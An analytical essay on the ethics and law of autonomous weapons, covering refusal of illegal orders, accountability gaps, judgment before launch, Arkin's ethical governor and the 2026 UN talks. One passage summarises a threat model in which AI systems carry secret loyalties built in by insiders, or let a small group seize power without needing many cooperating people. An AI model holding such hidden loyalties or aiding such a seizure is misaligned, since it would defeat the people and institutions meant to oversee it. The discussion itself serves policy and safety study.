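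Nobody at My Lai had ordered Thompson to shoot anyone, though he is often held up as the model of a soldier who refuses. Maples did refuse an order, and the killing went on without him. Thompson could do more because he came from outside the unit and had a radio and an armed crew. Refusal alone may not save many lives unless most of the people who receive a criminal order refuse, and at My Lai only a few did. For refusal to work as a check, an army also needs bystanders who can see what is happening and call someone with the power to stop it.

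### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or in intelligence posted a video telling American troops that they could refuse illegal orders. The best known is Mark Kelly, a senator, retired Navy captain and former astronaut. The members did not say which orders they meant. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reports that the head of US Southern Command and allies including Britain were then questioning the legality of American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, and that several courts were considering President Trump's use of the National Guard in American cities.

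Trump called the video seditious behaviour, "punishable by death", and later told Fox News that he was not threatening anyone with death. According to *Soudce zablokoval snahu Pentagonu degradovat Kellyho kvůli videovzkazu vojákům*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, prosecutors tried to charge the six under a law against interfering with the loyalty, morale or discipline of the armed forces. A grand jury refused in February 2026. Hegseth had meanwhile censured Kelly for having "counseled disobedience" and begun proceedings that could have cut his retired rank and pension. Two days after the grand jury's refusal, Judge Richard Leon blocked both measures (Rizzo, *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*).

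The government appealed, and at a hearing in May two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly. One remarked that the Naval Academy teaches every cadet what Kelly had said. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), an article on a celebrity news site, reported that the injunction was still in force and the appeal still pending in mid-September.

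The courts are deciding whether the Pentagon may punish Kelly, a retired officer, for his speech, not when troops must disobey orders. On the second question, his lawyers relied on the ordinary military rule that soldiers must presume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. The slogan "you can refuse illegal orders" fits this rule imperfectly. A soldier must refuse an order to murder someone, so "can" is too weak. But if he refuses an order he merely believes is illegal, and a court-martial finds it lawful, he can go to prison.

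The boat strikes show how hard it can be for a soldier to apply the rule. Many outside lawyers regard the strikes as unlawful killings, but government lawyers have approved them, and a drone crew can hardly be expected to recognize an order as clearly illegal when their own legal advisers say it isn't. The illegality looked clearer on 2 September 2025, when American forces hit a boat a second time and killed two survivors of the first strike. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. The administration says the second strike lawfully targeted the boat, and no public account describes anyone refusing to carry it out.

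### Rulers who need many hands

Refusal matters most when a government turns its forces on its own people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin and thousands of supporters had gathered. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army sent other commanders and later imprisoned him. Refusal is more likely to work when many officers refuse, because the ruler may not have time to replace them all.

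Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could free rulers from this dependence. They worry about three routes to power. A head of state could insist that military systems obey him personally. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which later systems might inherit if AI does much of the design work. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check for hidden loyalties, and that no small group control a large part of a country's military AI.

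This is a forecast, since no army yet has enough machines to hold a capital city without soldiers. But the argument doesn't depend on the machines being very clever. Suppose a plan needs ten unit commanders and fails if any one of them refuses. If each has a one in five chance of refusing, and they decide independently, all ten obey only about 11 percent of the time. If machines replace all ten units and a single operator with the same doubts controls them, the plan goes ahead 80 percent of the time. Real officers watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, and, as in Xu's case, one refusal may not be enough. Even so, a plan that depends on ten people can fail in more ways than a plan that depends on one.

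The argument therefore depends on how many people a ruler needs in order to use force, and having a person approve each attack may not address it. One loyal officer could carefully check every target before releasing each of a thousand drones, and the ruler would still need only that officer. A ship's automatic missile defence, by contrast, removes no check on a ruler, because nobody could use it to clear protesters from a square. People who accept this argument should worry most about machines that can police streets, guard buildings and make arrests.

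Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons against most moral objections, but accept that these weapons could let governments fight without the consent that mass mobilisation requires, and could undermine efforts to get soldiers to refuse to fight in unjust wars.

One possible remedy is to build machines that can refuse too, if anyone can make them do so reliably. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, includes a version of the political argument. It observes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic wants Claude to regard itself as one of these "many hands". Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help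 concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can check them, and whether they are acting openly.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the promise is missing where it matters most. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and told Time magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes from this that the constitution does not govern the military models. Anthropic's statement doesn't quite establish that, but he is right that the public has no assurance that the constitution governs them.

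A dispute in 2026 tested what else might restrain the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. American forces kept using Claude anyway in the war with Iran, including to identify targets. In August federal judge Rita Lin found the blacklisting illegal (Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). Abiri points out that the limits in this dispute came from a contract and one company's willingness to defend it. He thinks legislatures and treaties should set them instead.

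### Sparrow's three suspects

If nobody refuses and the wrong people die, someone should at least have to answer for it. In *Killer Robots* (2007) the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would make this impossible. He imagined an aircraft under the control of sophisticated software that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considered who could fairly take the pilot's place:

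- The programmers built a system that learns from experience, so they could not predict or control what it would do.
- The commander who launched it is in the position of an officer whose subordinate disobeys. An officer answers for the orders he gives, but not for what a subordinate does against them.
- The machine itself is no use as a defendant, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer or have its desires frustrated. If engineers built a machine that could, its life would probably matter morally, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone.

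Sparrow concluded that armies must not use weapons that will regularly cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. He thought the least we owe an enemy is that somebody accepts responsibility for killing him. Here he drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even violence must be directed at the other person as a person.

The argument applies only to a weapon with an intermediate degree of independence. If it has too little, its users are responsible for what it does, and if it has enough, the weapon itself is. Sparrow compared the intermediate case to the position of child soldiers. Simpson and Müller think the comparison counts against his argument. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in northern Uganda and made them kill, and people readily blame its leader, Joseph Kony, for the killings. Simpson and Müller say the same holds when the task is harmless, since an adult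 who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes.

This argument is convincing when a commander knows, or ought to know, that the weapon is likely to go wrong. It is less helpful when engineers have tested the weapon for years, the commander uses it as instructed, and it kills a family anyway, because nobody has behaved like Kony or the careless car owner.

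### Tolerable risk

Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame for such a death, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. They start from how people assign blame when a bridge collapses. Its designers have to make it strong enough for specified loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and the required degree of reliability is its "tolerance level". If the limit is five tonnes and someone drives a seven-tonne lorry across, the driver is to blame for the collapse. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, he is to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

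For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level would include how reliably it attacks only fighters. Governments would set and enforce the level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions of use. Each would be to blame for failing to do their part. If they all did their parts and the weapon still killed, say, one civilian for every hundred fighters, no one would be to blame for that civilian's death.

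A civilian, though, has not agreed to the risk and gets no obvious benefit from the weapon. Simpson and Müller answer that she should compare this risk with the one she would face from an army of human soldiers. If the machines expose her to less danger, she gains. Simpson and Müller require the weapon to be less dangerous to civilians than an all-human force and as safe for them as technology allows. An army may not accept more danger to civilians to protect its own troops.

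They use an example, adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, to show why the total number of deaths is not enough. In it, twenty million people each face a small risk of dying, and a government can choose among ways of reducing that risk.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Cut the risk for most, raise it for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
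| Remove the risk for half, halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

Raising the risk for a million people saves nine more lives than halving everyone's risk, but those people could reasonably object that they become five times as likely to die so that the rest are safer. Under the last policy nobody is worse off, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons resemble this policy, because the army's own soldiers escape the danger altogether and civilians on the other side face less than before.

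However, the comparison treats those civilians as one group with one level of risk. Simpson and Müller suggest that robots could patrol areas held by Islamic State and attack pickup trucks with mounted machine guns. Such a robot might be safer than soldiers for most residents but more dangerous for a plumber who carries pipes on his truck. The average risk would fall while his rose, which is the pattern they reject. They could require testers to look for people like him, but then a weapon would have to pass a much harder test than being safer on average.

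Simpson and Müller's condition also concerns risk within a given war. If a government fights more wars because its own soldiers no longer die in them, a weapon that is safer for civilians in each battle could still put them in more danger overall. They call this a serious objection and do not resolve it.

Their reply to Sparrow's point about respect is weaker. They predict that people will get used to robots, as they got used to artillery and to supermarket self-checkouts, and will stop finding it disrespectful to leave killing to a machine. This may be right, but people can get used to something that wrongs them. Their argument does show that robots aren't the only cause of deaths for which no one is to blame, and that it can be permissible to risk such a death.

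### Making states pay

Someone who is not to blame for a harm may still owe something to the people harmed. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. A company may be justified in selling the drug because it does more good than harm, and still owe those patients compensation.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed something similar for war in *War Torts* (2016). An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having intended it or acted recklessly. War crimes generally require one or the other, so no court could convict anyone. Crootof thinks it would be a mistake to broaden criminal law just so that someone could be convicted, because a conviction is supposed to mark a person as morally guilty. She proposes using tort law, under which people pay for harm they cause, sometimes even when they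 were careful. A company that stores explosives, for example, may have to compensate its neighbours for a blast it took care to prevent. Similarly, a state would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, and victims would not have to prove that any individual was at fault.

The proposal would give victims compensation, which a trial of the commander usually doesn't, and it would give the state a reason to buy safer weapons. The main difficulty is collecting the money. The law of war has required states to pay compensation for violations since 1907, but victims have had hardly any way to claim it themselves, and national courts often refuse to hear claims about foreign wars. A rich state might also treat the payments as a running cost. And money would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to accept responsibility for the death. Crootof rightly presents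 her scheme as an addition to criminal trials rather than a replacement for them.

### How often people answer for their own decisions

Sparrow contrasts the robot aircraft with a human pilot who would "immediately" face a charge. The record of human armies is much less reassuring. The US Army charged about two dozen men over My Lai and its cover-up, and convicted only Calley. He received a life sentence, but President Nixon moved him to house arrest within days, and he was free after about three and a half years. The men convicted over Kafr Qasim were all out of prison by 1960. A court fined the brigade commander, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, one piastre, a coin worth very little, for exceeding his authority.

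More recent figures are not much better. In *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024), the New Yorker journalist Parker Yesko describes a database of 781 possible war crimes by Americans, mostly in Iraq and Afghanistan, that the military had investigated since 2001. Investigators dismissed about 65 percent of them. The 151 cases with good evidence of a crime involved 572 alleged perpetrators, of whom 130 (about 23 percent) were convicted. Fewer than one in five went to prison or other confinement, and the median sentence was eight months.

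Some of the people who were not convicted may have been innocent, and a database of investigations leaves out unreported crimes. Many civilian deaths involve no crime, because the law excuses mistakes that a reasonable commander could have made. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged none, saying the crew had not known it was a hospital. So the gap that Sparrow feared already exists for many deaths that people cause.

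Sparrow could reply that his argument requires only that someone can fairly be held responsible, whether or not they are prosecuted. A government that fails to punish murderers could start doing so, but only if there is someone guilty to punish. This difference matters for deliberate killings like those at My Lai. It matters little for honest mistakes like the one the Pentagon described at Kunduz, where the law would blame nobody even with a human crew. And a commander who sends out a weapon he knows to be unreliable can be prosecuted just like one who orders a reckless air strike, and is about as likely to avoid it.

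## The view that judgment before launch is enough

Before an autonomous weapon finds a target, people have designed it, tested it, approved it and decided to launch it. Many military lawyers think these decisions can supply all the human judgment that the law of war requires. In their view, a commander may let a weapon choose its own targets if he first limits what it can attack, where and for how long, so that whatever it does within those limits will be lawful.

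### Making the decisions earlier

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, gave this view its best-known legal defence in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They distinguish weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. A machine that can't tell a civilian from a fighter does not necessarily fail this test, because a military could still use it against tanks in an empty desert or warships on the open sea. Sending the same machine into a city might be a war crime. To ban the whole category under existing law, critics would have to show that it has no lawful use.

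Schmitt and Thurnher then asked who would make each judgment the targeting rules require. The people who program the weapon decide how sure it must be before it attacks, and a commander can demand more certainty where civilians are present. Proportionality is harder. Software might estimate civilian harm much as planners already do, but Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that a machine would soon be able to judge what a target is worth, since that depends on how the battle is going. People could set the value beforehand, for example by capping the civilian harm they would accept for destroying a tank, and revise it as the situation changes.

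That last condition matters because a target's military value can change. Suppose a commander accepts two civilian deaths to destroy a tank guarding a bridge his army needs. By noon the army has crossed somewhere else and the tank matters much less, but the weapon will keep applying the figure of two until somebody changes it. The proposal therefore works only if the weapon stays in contact with its users or finishes its job before the figure goes out of date.

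### What a pilot decides today

A common reply is that a person at the controls would notice the change. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who studied military targeting, thinks this reply overestimates what the last person in the chain does now. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she follows a planned F-16 air strike through the stages that NATO forces use. As in the strike on the bomb workshop, other people choose the target and the weapon and approve the attack before a pilot receives it. The pilot may be dropping satellite-guided bombs through cloud, on coordinates that other people have checked, and often can't tell whether the building below is a bomb workshop or a bakery.

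Ekelhof concludes that control over force is spread across an organisation, and that debates about a lone operator and his weapon overlook most of that control. This is persuasive as a description. It also explains why requiring somebody to press a button would achieve little, since a pilot could press it while knowing almost nothing.

This view is weaker as a defence of autonomous weapons, and Ekelhof doesn't offer it as one. In her example of an air strike, the analysts and the commander chose the specific building. When a weapon searches an area for anything that matches a profile, the organisation may have chosen only a type of target, in which case nobody at any stage has considered the particular target it hits.

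### Torpedoes and mines

Armies and navies have fought this way for decades, however. Heller uses two American naval weapons as precedents, the Mark 46 torpedo and the CAPTOR mine. An aircraft or ship launches a Mark 46 towards where its crew thinks a submarine is. The torpedo then searches by sonar and homes in on what it finds. CAPTOR, which the US Navy deployed from about 1979, was a Mark 46 in a capsule moored in deep water. It could listen there for months, ignoring surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a submarine. The sailors who laid it did not know which submarine it would sink or when.

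Heller argues that a person has still decided to kill in such cases, because these weapons only carry out rules that people have given them. He thinks critics treat the machine as a decision-maker when whoever determined "which kinds of individuals and objects the machine will target" made the real decision. He quotes Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, as demanding that a human being "decide afresh" each time. Heller and Heyns may agree about the facts here, which are that somebody decided to sink submarines in that stretch of water but nobody singled out that submarine. They disagree about whether the general decision is enough.

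CAPTOR shows that a navy could field such a weapon openly, but its military targets were unusually easy to identify because nearly every large submarine is a warship and no civilians live under the sea. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Moored contact mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss. When states first dealt with weapons that act after release, they limited when and where the weapons could act but did not require a person to approve each explosion.

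### Which limits make a weapon lawful

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) applies the same idea to modern weapons. The principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, so a weapon with a crude sensor may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. In a war between regular armies, much of the fighting consists of destroying equipment, and telling a tank from a lorry is a problem of object recognition. An anti-radiation missile needs to recognise only the radar signals it homes in on.

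Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for armour. Using it near a building site may be unlawful. To decide, a commander has to ask whether he should expect civilians there, whether the weapon is likely to hit them, whether another weapon would reduce the danger, and whether the remaining harm would be excessive. Wood thinks using the weapon could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is vital and nothing more accurate is available.

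The argument becomes less convincing when the targets are people. Wood points out that a soldier who wants to surrender must make that clear, and that software can recognise raised hands or a dropped rifle. For the wounded, Wood relies on the legal rule that fighters are judged on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and must spare him if he can no longer fight, but a pilot overhead can't know this and has no duty to.

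That is right about the pilot, but an army might exploit it by choosing a weapon that detects very little and then pleading ignorance. The duty of precaution limits this, because a commander must take feasible steps to verify that the law allows him to attack his targets, and the law forbids attacks on the wounded. But the rule on choosing weapons mentions only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so it protects wounded soldiers less than it protects a civilian such as the driver of an excavator.

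### A drone that hunts radars

A hypothetical case shows what a commander would have to work out. An air force wants to send aircraft through a corridor at three in the morning. The enemy carries its air-defence radars on trucks and switches them on for only a few minutes at a time, so nobody can give a pilot the coordinates quickly enough. The commander has a loitering drone, similar to Israel's Harpy, that listens for radar signals and dives on the source. He can set the type of radar it attacks, a search area of 20 by 10 kilometres and a time limit of two hours. If the drone finds nothing, it crashes itself in an empty field.

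Before he launches it, the commander needs to know:

- What else might match the target. The drone recognises a radar by its frequency, the timing of its pulses and the sweep of its beam. Tests have to show whether it could confuse the target with an airport's radar, a weather station or his own side's equipment.
- Which transmitters are in the area. Aircraft may have recorded the signals there for several days, but a civilian radar that was off all week would not appear in the recordings.
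- Where the truck might be when the drone finds it. An orchard and the car park of a block of flats are both possible.
- How long the radar will matter. Destroying it at half past two may save an aircrew. After the last aircraft has gone home, the advantage is much smaller.
- What the drone does if the signal stops. In April 1999 a NATO anti-radiation missile aimed at Yugoslav air defences hit a house on the edge of Sofia, in neighbouring Bulgaria. It killed nobody.
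- Whether anyone can still call the drone off, and whether enemy jamming would prevent it.

Suppose there is a town in one corner of the area, and analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that the truck will be parked there. A strike in the town would kill eight civilians, and a strike anywhere else would kill none. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.05 × 8, or 0.4, which many commanders would accept to protect a dozen aircraft. But if the truck is in the town, the drone will kill eight civilians, whereas an officer watching the car park might have waited for the truck to leave.

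The law is unclear about which calculation he should use. If the "attack" is the launch, he may weigh the average, but if it is the drone's final dive, he must justify the eight deaths separately. He can avoid the problem by removing the town from the search area. The drone will then miss any radar hidden there, but he would have approved every strike it can still make.

The time limit matters for a similar reason. Suppose an event that would change his mind, such as a refugee convoy stopping in the orchard, happens in the area about once every 50 hours. If these events come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is about 4 percent in two hours and 76 percent in three days. His decision is probably still good when the drone strikes that night, but probably not by the end of a three-day mission.

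### Lieblich's dilemma

Lieblich answers the defenders of judgment before launch with a dilemma. If the commander can foresee exactly how the weapon will operate, the weapon is too simple to satisfy the complex standards of international humanitarian law. If the commander can't, the decision to kill was not really his, and people's habit of relying on computers makes the problem worse.

The radar drone is too simple to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, but it doesn't need to if the commander has already done so and nothing likely to happen within the limits he set would change his judgment. The first half of the dilemma assumes that a weapon must satisfy the law's standards by its own reasoning, which a bullet cannot do either. Article 57 places the duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks.

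The second half requires the commander to foresee too much. He can judge whether the strike would be lawful without knowing which radar the drone will hit or at what minute, because he knows that it will hit a military radar in open country before four o'clock, if it hits anything.

So tight limits escape the dilemma, but only for some targets. A military radar is a lawful target wherever it stands. Whether a pickup truck, a bridge or a man with a phone is one may depend on how the truck, bridge or phone is being used at that moment, and a commander can't determine that two hours ahead. The weapon would have to make the judgment itself, and the more complicated its judgment, the harder it is to predict. Lieblich is right about these targets. He also notes that a rigid program can still be unpredictable, and Wood's excavator could be an example, so the commander needs test results as well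 as a map.

Limits also don't answer the arguments about restraint and respect. The commander can spare every radar crew in the area by keeping the drone on the ground, but once he launches it, he can't decide to spare a particular crew on the grounds that the war will be over in the morning. And if the duty not to fix decisions in advance applies up to the last second, as Lieblich believes, even a commander with perfect foresight would breach it by launching the drone.

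### What the Pentagon requires

American policy accepts judgment before launch. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained at the UN that no single level suits every weapon, and that the phrase refers to human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The phrase does not require a person to control the weapon by hand or approve each target. The directive does not require "a human in the loop", although people often say that US policy does.

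It does contain limits like those in the radar example. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its users' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Developers have to test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from it, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks.

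The 2023 text of the directive was still current in February 2026, when a contract between the Pentagon and OpenAI cited it by date. No replacement appears to have become public since. Because the directive is policy and not law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, though the law requires it to tell congressional committees within 30 days of a change.

That weakness was part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Since no American law prohibits autonomous weapons in general, the phrase would let the Pentagon put Claude in such a weapon whenever its own policy allowed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected on practical grounds. He wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that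 current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Earlier that day a Pentagon spokesman had said that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

The spokesman's assurance of human involvement is compatible with a weapon that chooses all its own targets, because launching a drone is a form of human involvement. Amodei's objection is also compatible with the view that judgment before launch is enough, because a commander can't foresee what a weapon will do if its software is unreliable. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides that a system is ready. Anthropic wanted a veto in the contract, and the Pentagon wanted its own testers and officials to have the final say. OpenAI accepted wording that bars its models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. On its plain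 meaning, what that clause forbids would change if the policy did.

### What states agreed in September 2026

Other governments argued over the same question at the UN, in a group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 parties decide by consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether people could exercise judgment and control "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". The draft then required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026 the wording had become "human judgement and control", and the final report in September refers to "control and human judgment".

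The change of order was deliberate. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the last sessions, Israel's delegate objected that the older phrase could suggest continuous human control of the weapon while it operates. She wanted the wording to let people exercise judgment by designing and configuring the weapon, planning the mission and deciding whether to activate the weapon. Britain also supported the new order, saying that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an army needs. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

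A proposed amendment would have gone further and required people to be able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Canada thought the necessary steps could come before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Bangladesh feared that indirect control would become a formality.

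The group adopted its report by consensus. The formal date is 4 September, but the talks ran into the early hours of the next day after the chair proposed to "stop the clock". Presenting the report the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise them and lists measures to help them do so. He mentioned a requirement, close to what the radar commander needs, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

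The text is not binding, and states read it differently. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. It also said that weapons may act autonomously within mission limits that a human has already authorised. Russia later said that states should choose their own forms of human control. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Reuters' account of the last night, says Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment.

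Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the states that weakened the text. The final version lost references to ethics, design and development, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Removing predictability and reliability is the strangest of these cuts if judgment before launch is supposed to be enough. A commander who relies on that judgment needs a predictable weapon more than a commander who can watch and intervene does.

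The report also defines the weapons it covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, the chair explained that its definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. He distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have chosen themselves and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A drone that may attack any radar of a given type chooses from a class of targets, so the rules on control and human judgment would apply to it.

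### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC does not demand a human decision about every target, although it is often seen as an opponent of these weapons. Its delegate told the United Nations group that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. People must control the weapon's effects, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them in the circumstances of a specific attack. This is compatible with judgment before launch if the limits are tight enough.

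The ICRC wants much tighter limits than those states agreed. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked for two additions to the July draft. One would confine autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. These are unlikely to become civilian between launch and impact, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren when the weapon reaches it.

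The other addition would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or sick. It also worries that police forces would adopt these weapons and that criminals would get hold of them. Wood would reply that software can recognise a surrender. The ICRC's caution still seems justified, because a commander would have to be confident before launch that the software would work for every soldier the weapon might meet, and a wounded man in a ditch may give no signal.

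Its limits would permit the radar drone, with the town excluded and a two-hour time limit. But they would rule out many weapons that armies most want, including drones that hunt infantry. At the talks, the ICRC added that users must be able to restrict a weapon's area and duration of operation, and it supported restoring a reference to the number of attacks. It did not propose a maximum for any of the three.

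### The November conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference, to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report, says around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and under the consensus rule one objection would have been enough to block it.

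Early on 21 November the conference settled on a weaker mandate. The group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument about how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and will then recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

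Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. A News reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. Stop Killer Robots had already named the Assembly as another place to negotiate. No single country can block a vote there, but the United States and Russia could refuse to join the resulting treaty.

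## The view that machines could do better, and how well people decide

A treaty banning autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths if the weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since about 2007 that they could. He claims that a machine could obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers, whose record he thinks is poor, though he doesn't expect any machine to behave perfectly in battle.

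### Arkin's case

Arkin set out his reasons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The most persuasive is that a machine has no life to protect, which is also Zając's point about mercy. A soldier at a checkpoint has a strong reason to fire early at an approaching car, but a robot could let it reach the barrier. If the car exploded, the army would lose some equipment. Some of the Afghans whom troops killed after wrongly inferring hostile intent might have lived if the troops had been able to wait.

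Machines also don't get angry or frightened. The company that went into My Lai had lost men to mines and booby traps in the weeks before. Arkin adds that stress distorts what people perceive. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking jet might. Arkin attributes this to "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information into the story they already expect.

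He has also designed software, called an ethical governor, that is supposed to do better. It sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes to fire. The governor holds a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a list of orders to use force against particular targets. It lets the robot fire only if at least one order applies and no prohibition does. It also searches for the weapon and aiming point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and blocks the shot if even the best option would cause more harm than is permitted.

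Arkin's team ran the governor in a simulation modelled on a real case from 2006. An American drone had filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, and the Americans held fire because their rules prohibited attacks on cemeteries. The simulated aircraft also held fire. This is good evidence that the logic works on correct information, but the researchers had specified that the men were Taliban and that the place was a cemetery, which are the difficult things to establish in the field.

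Arkin's recommendations are fairly cautious. He would limit such robots to narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings or finding snipers, with soldiers nearby, and he has supported a moratorium while research continues. He also suggests that a robot could report crimes by the soldiers around it, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do that just as well.

The argument from self-preservation depends on the commander being willing to lose the machine. An army might program an expensive robot to defend itself, and most checkpoints would still have soldiers behind the barrier.

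### Real soldiers and ideal ones

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) use the term "techno-pessimists" for scholars who insist that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL. They argue that these critics wrongly compare the machine with an ideal soldier instead of the real soldier it would replace.

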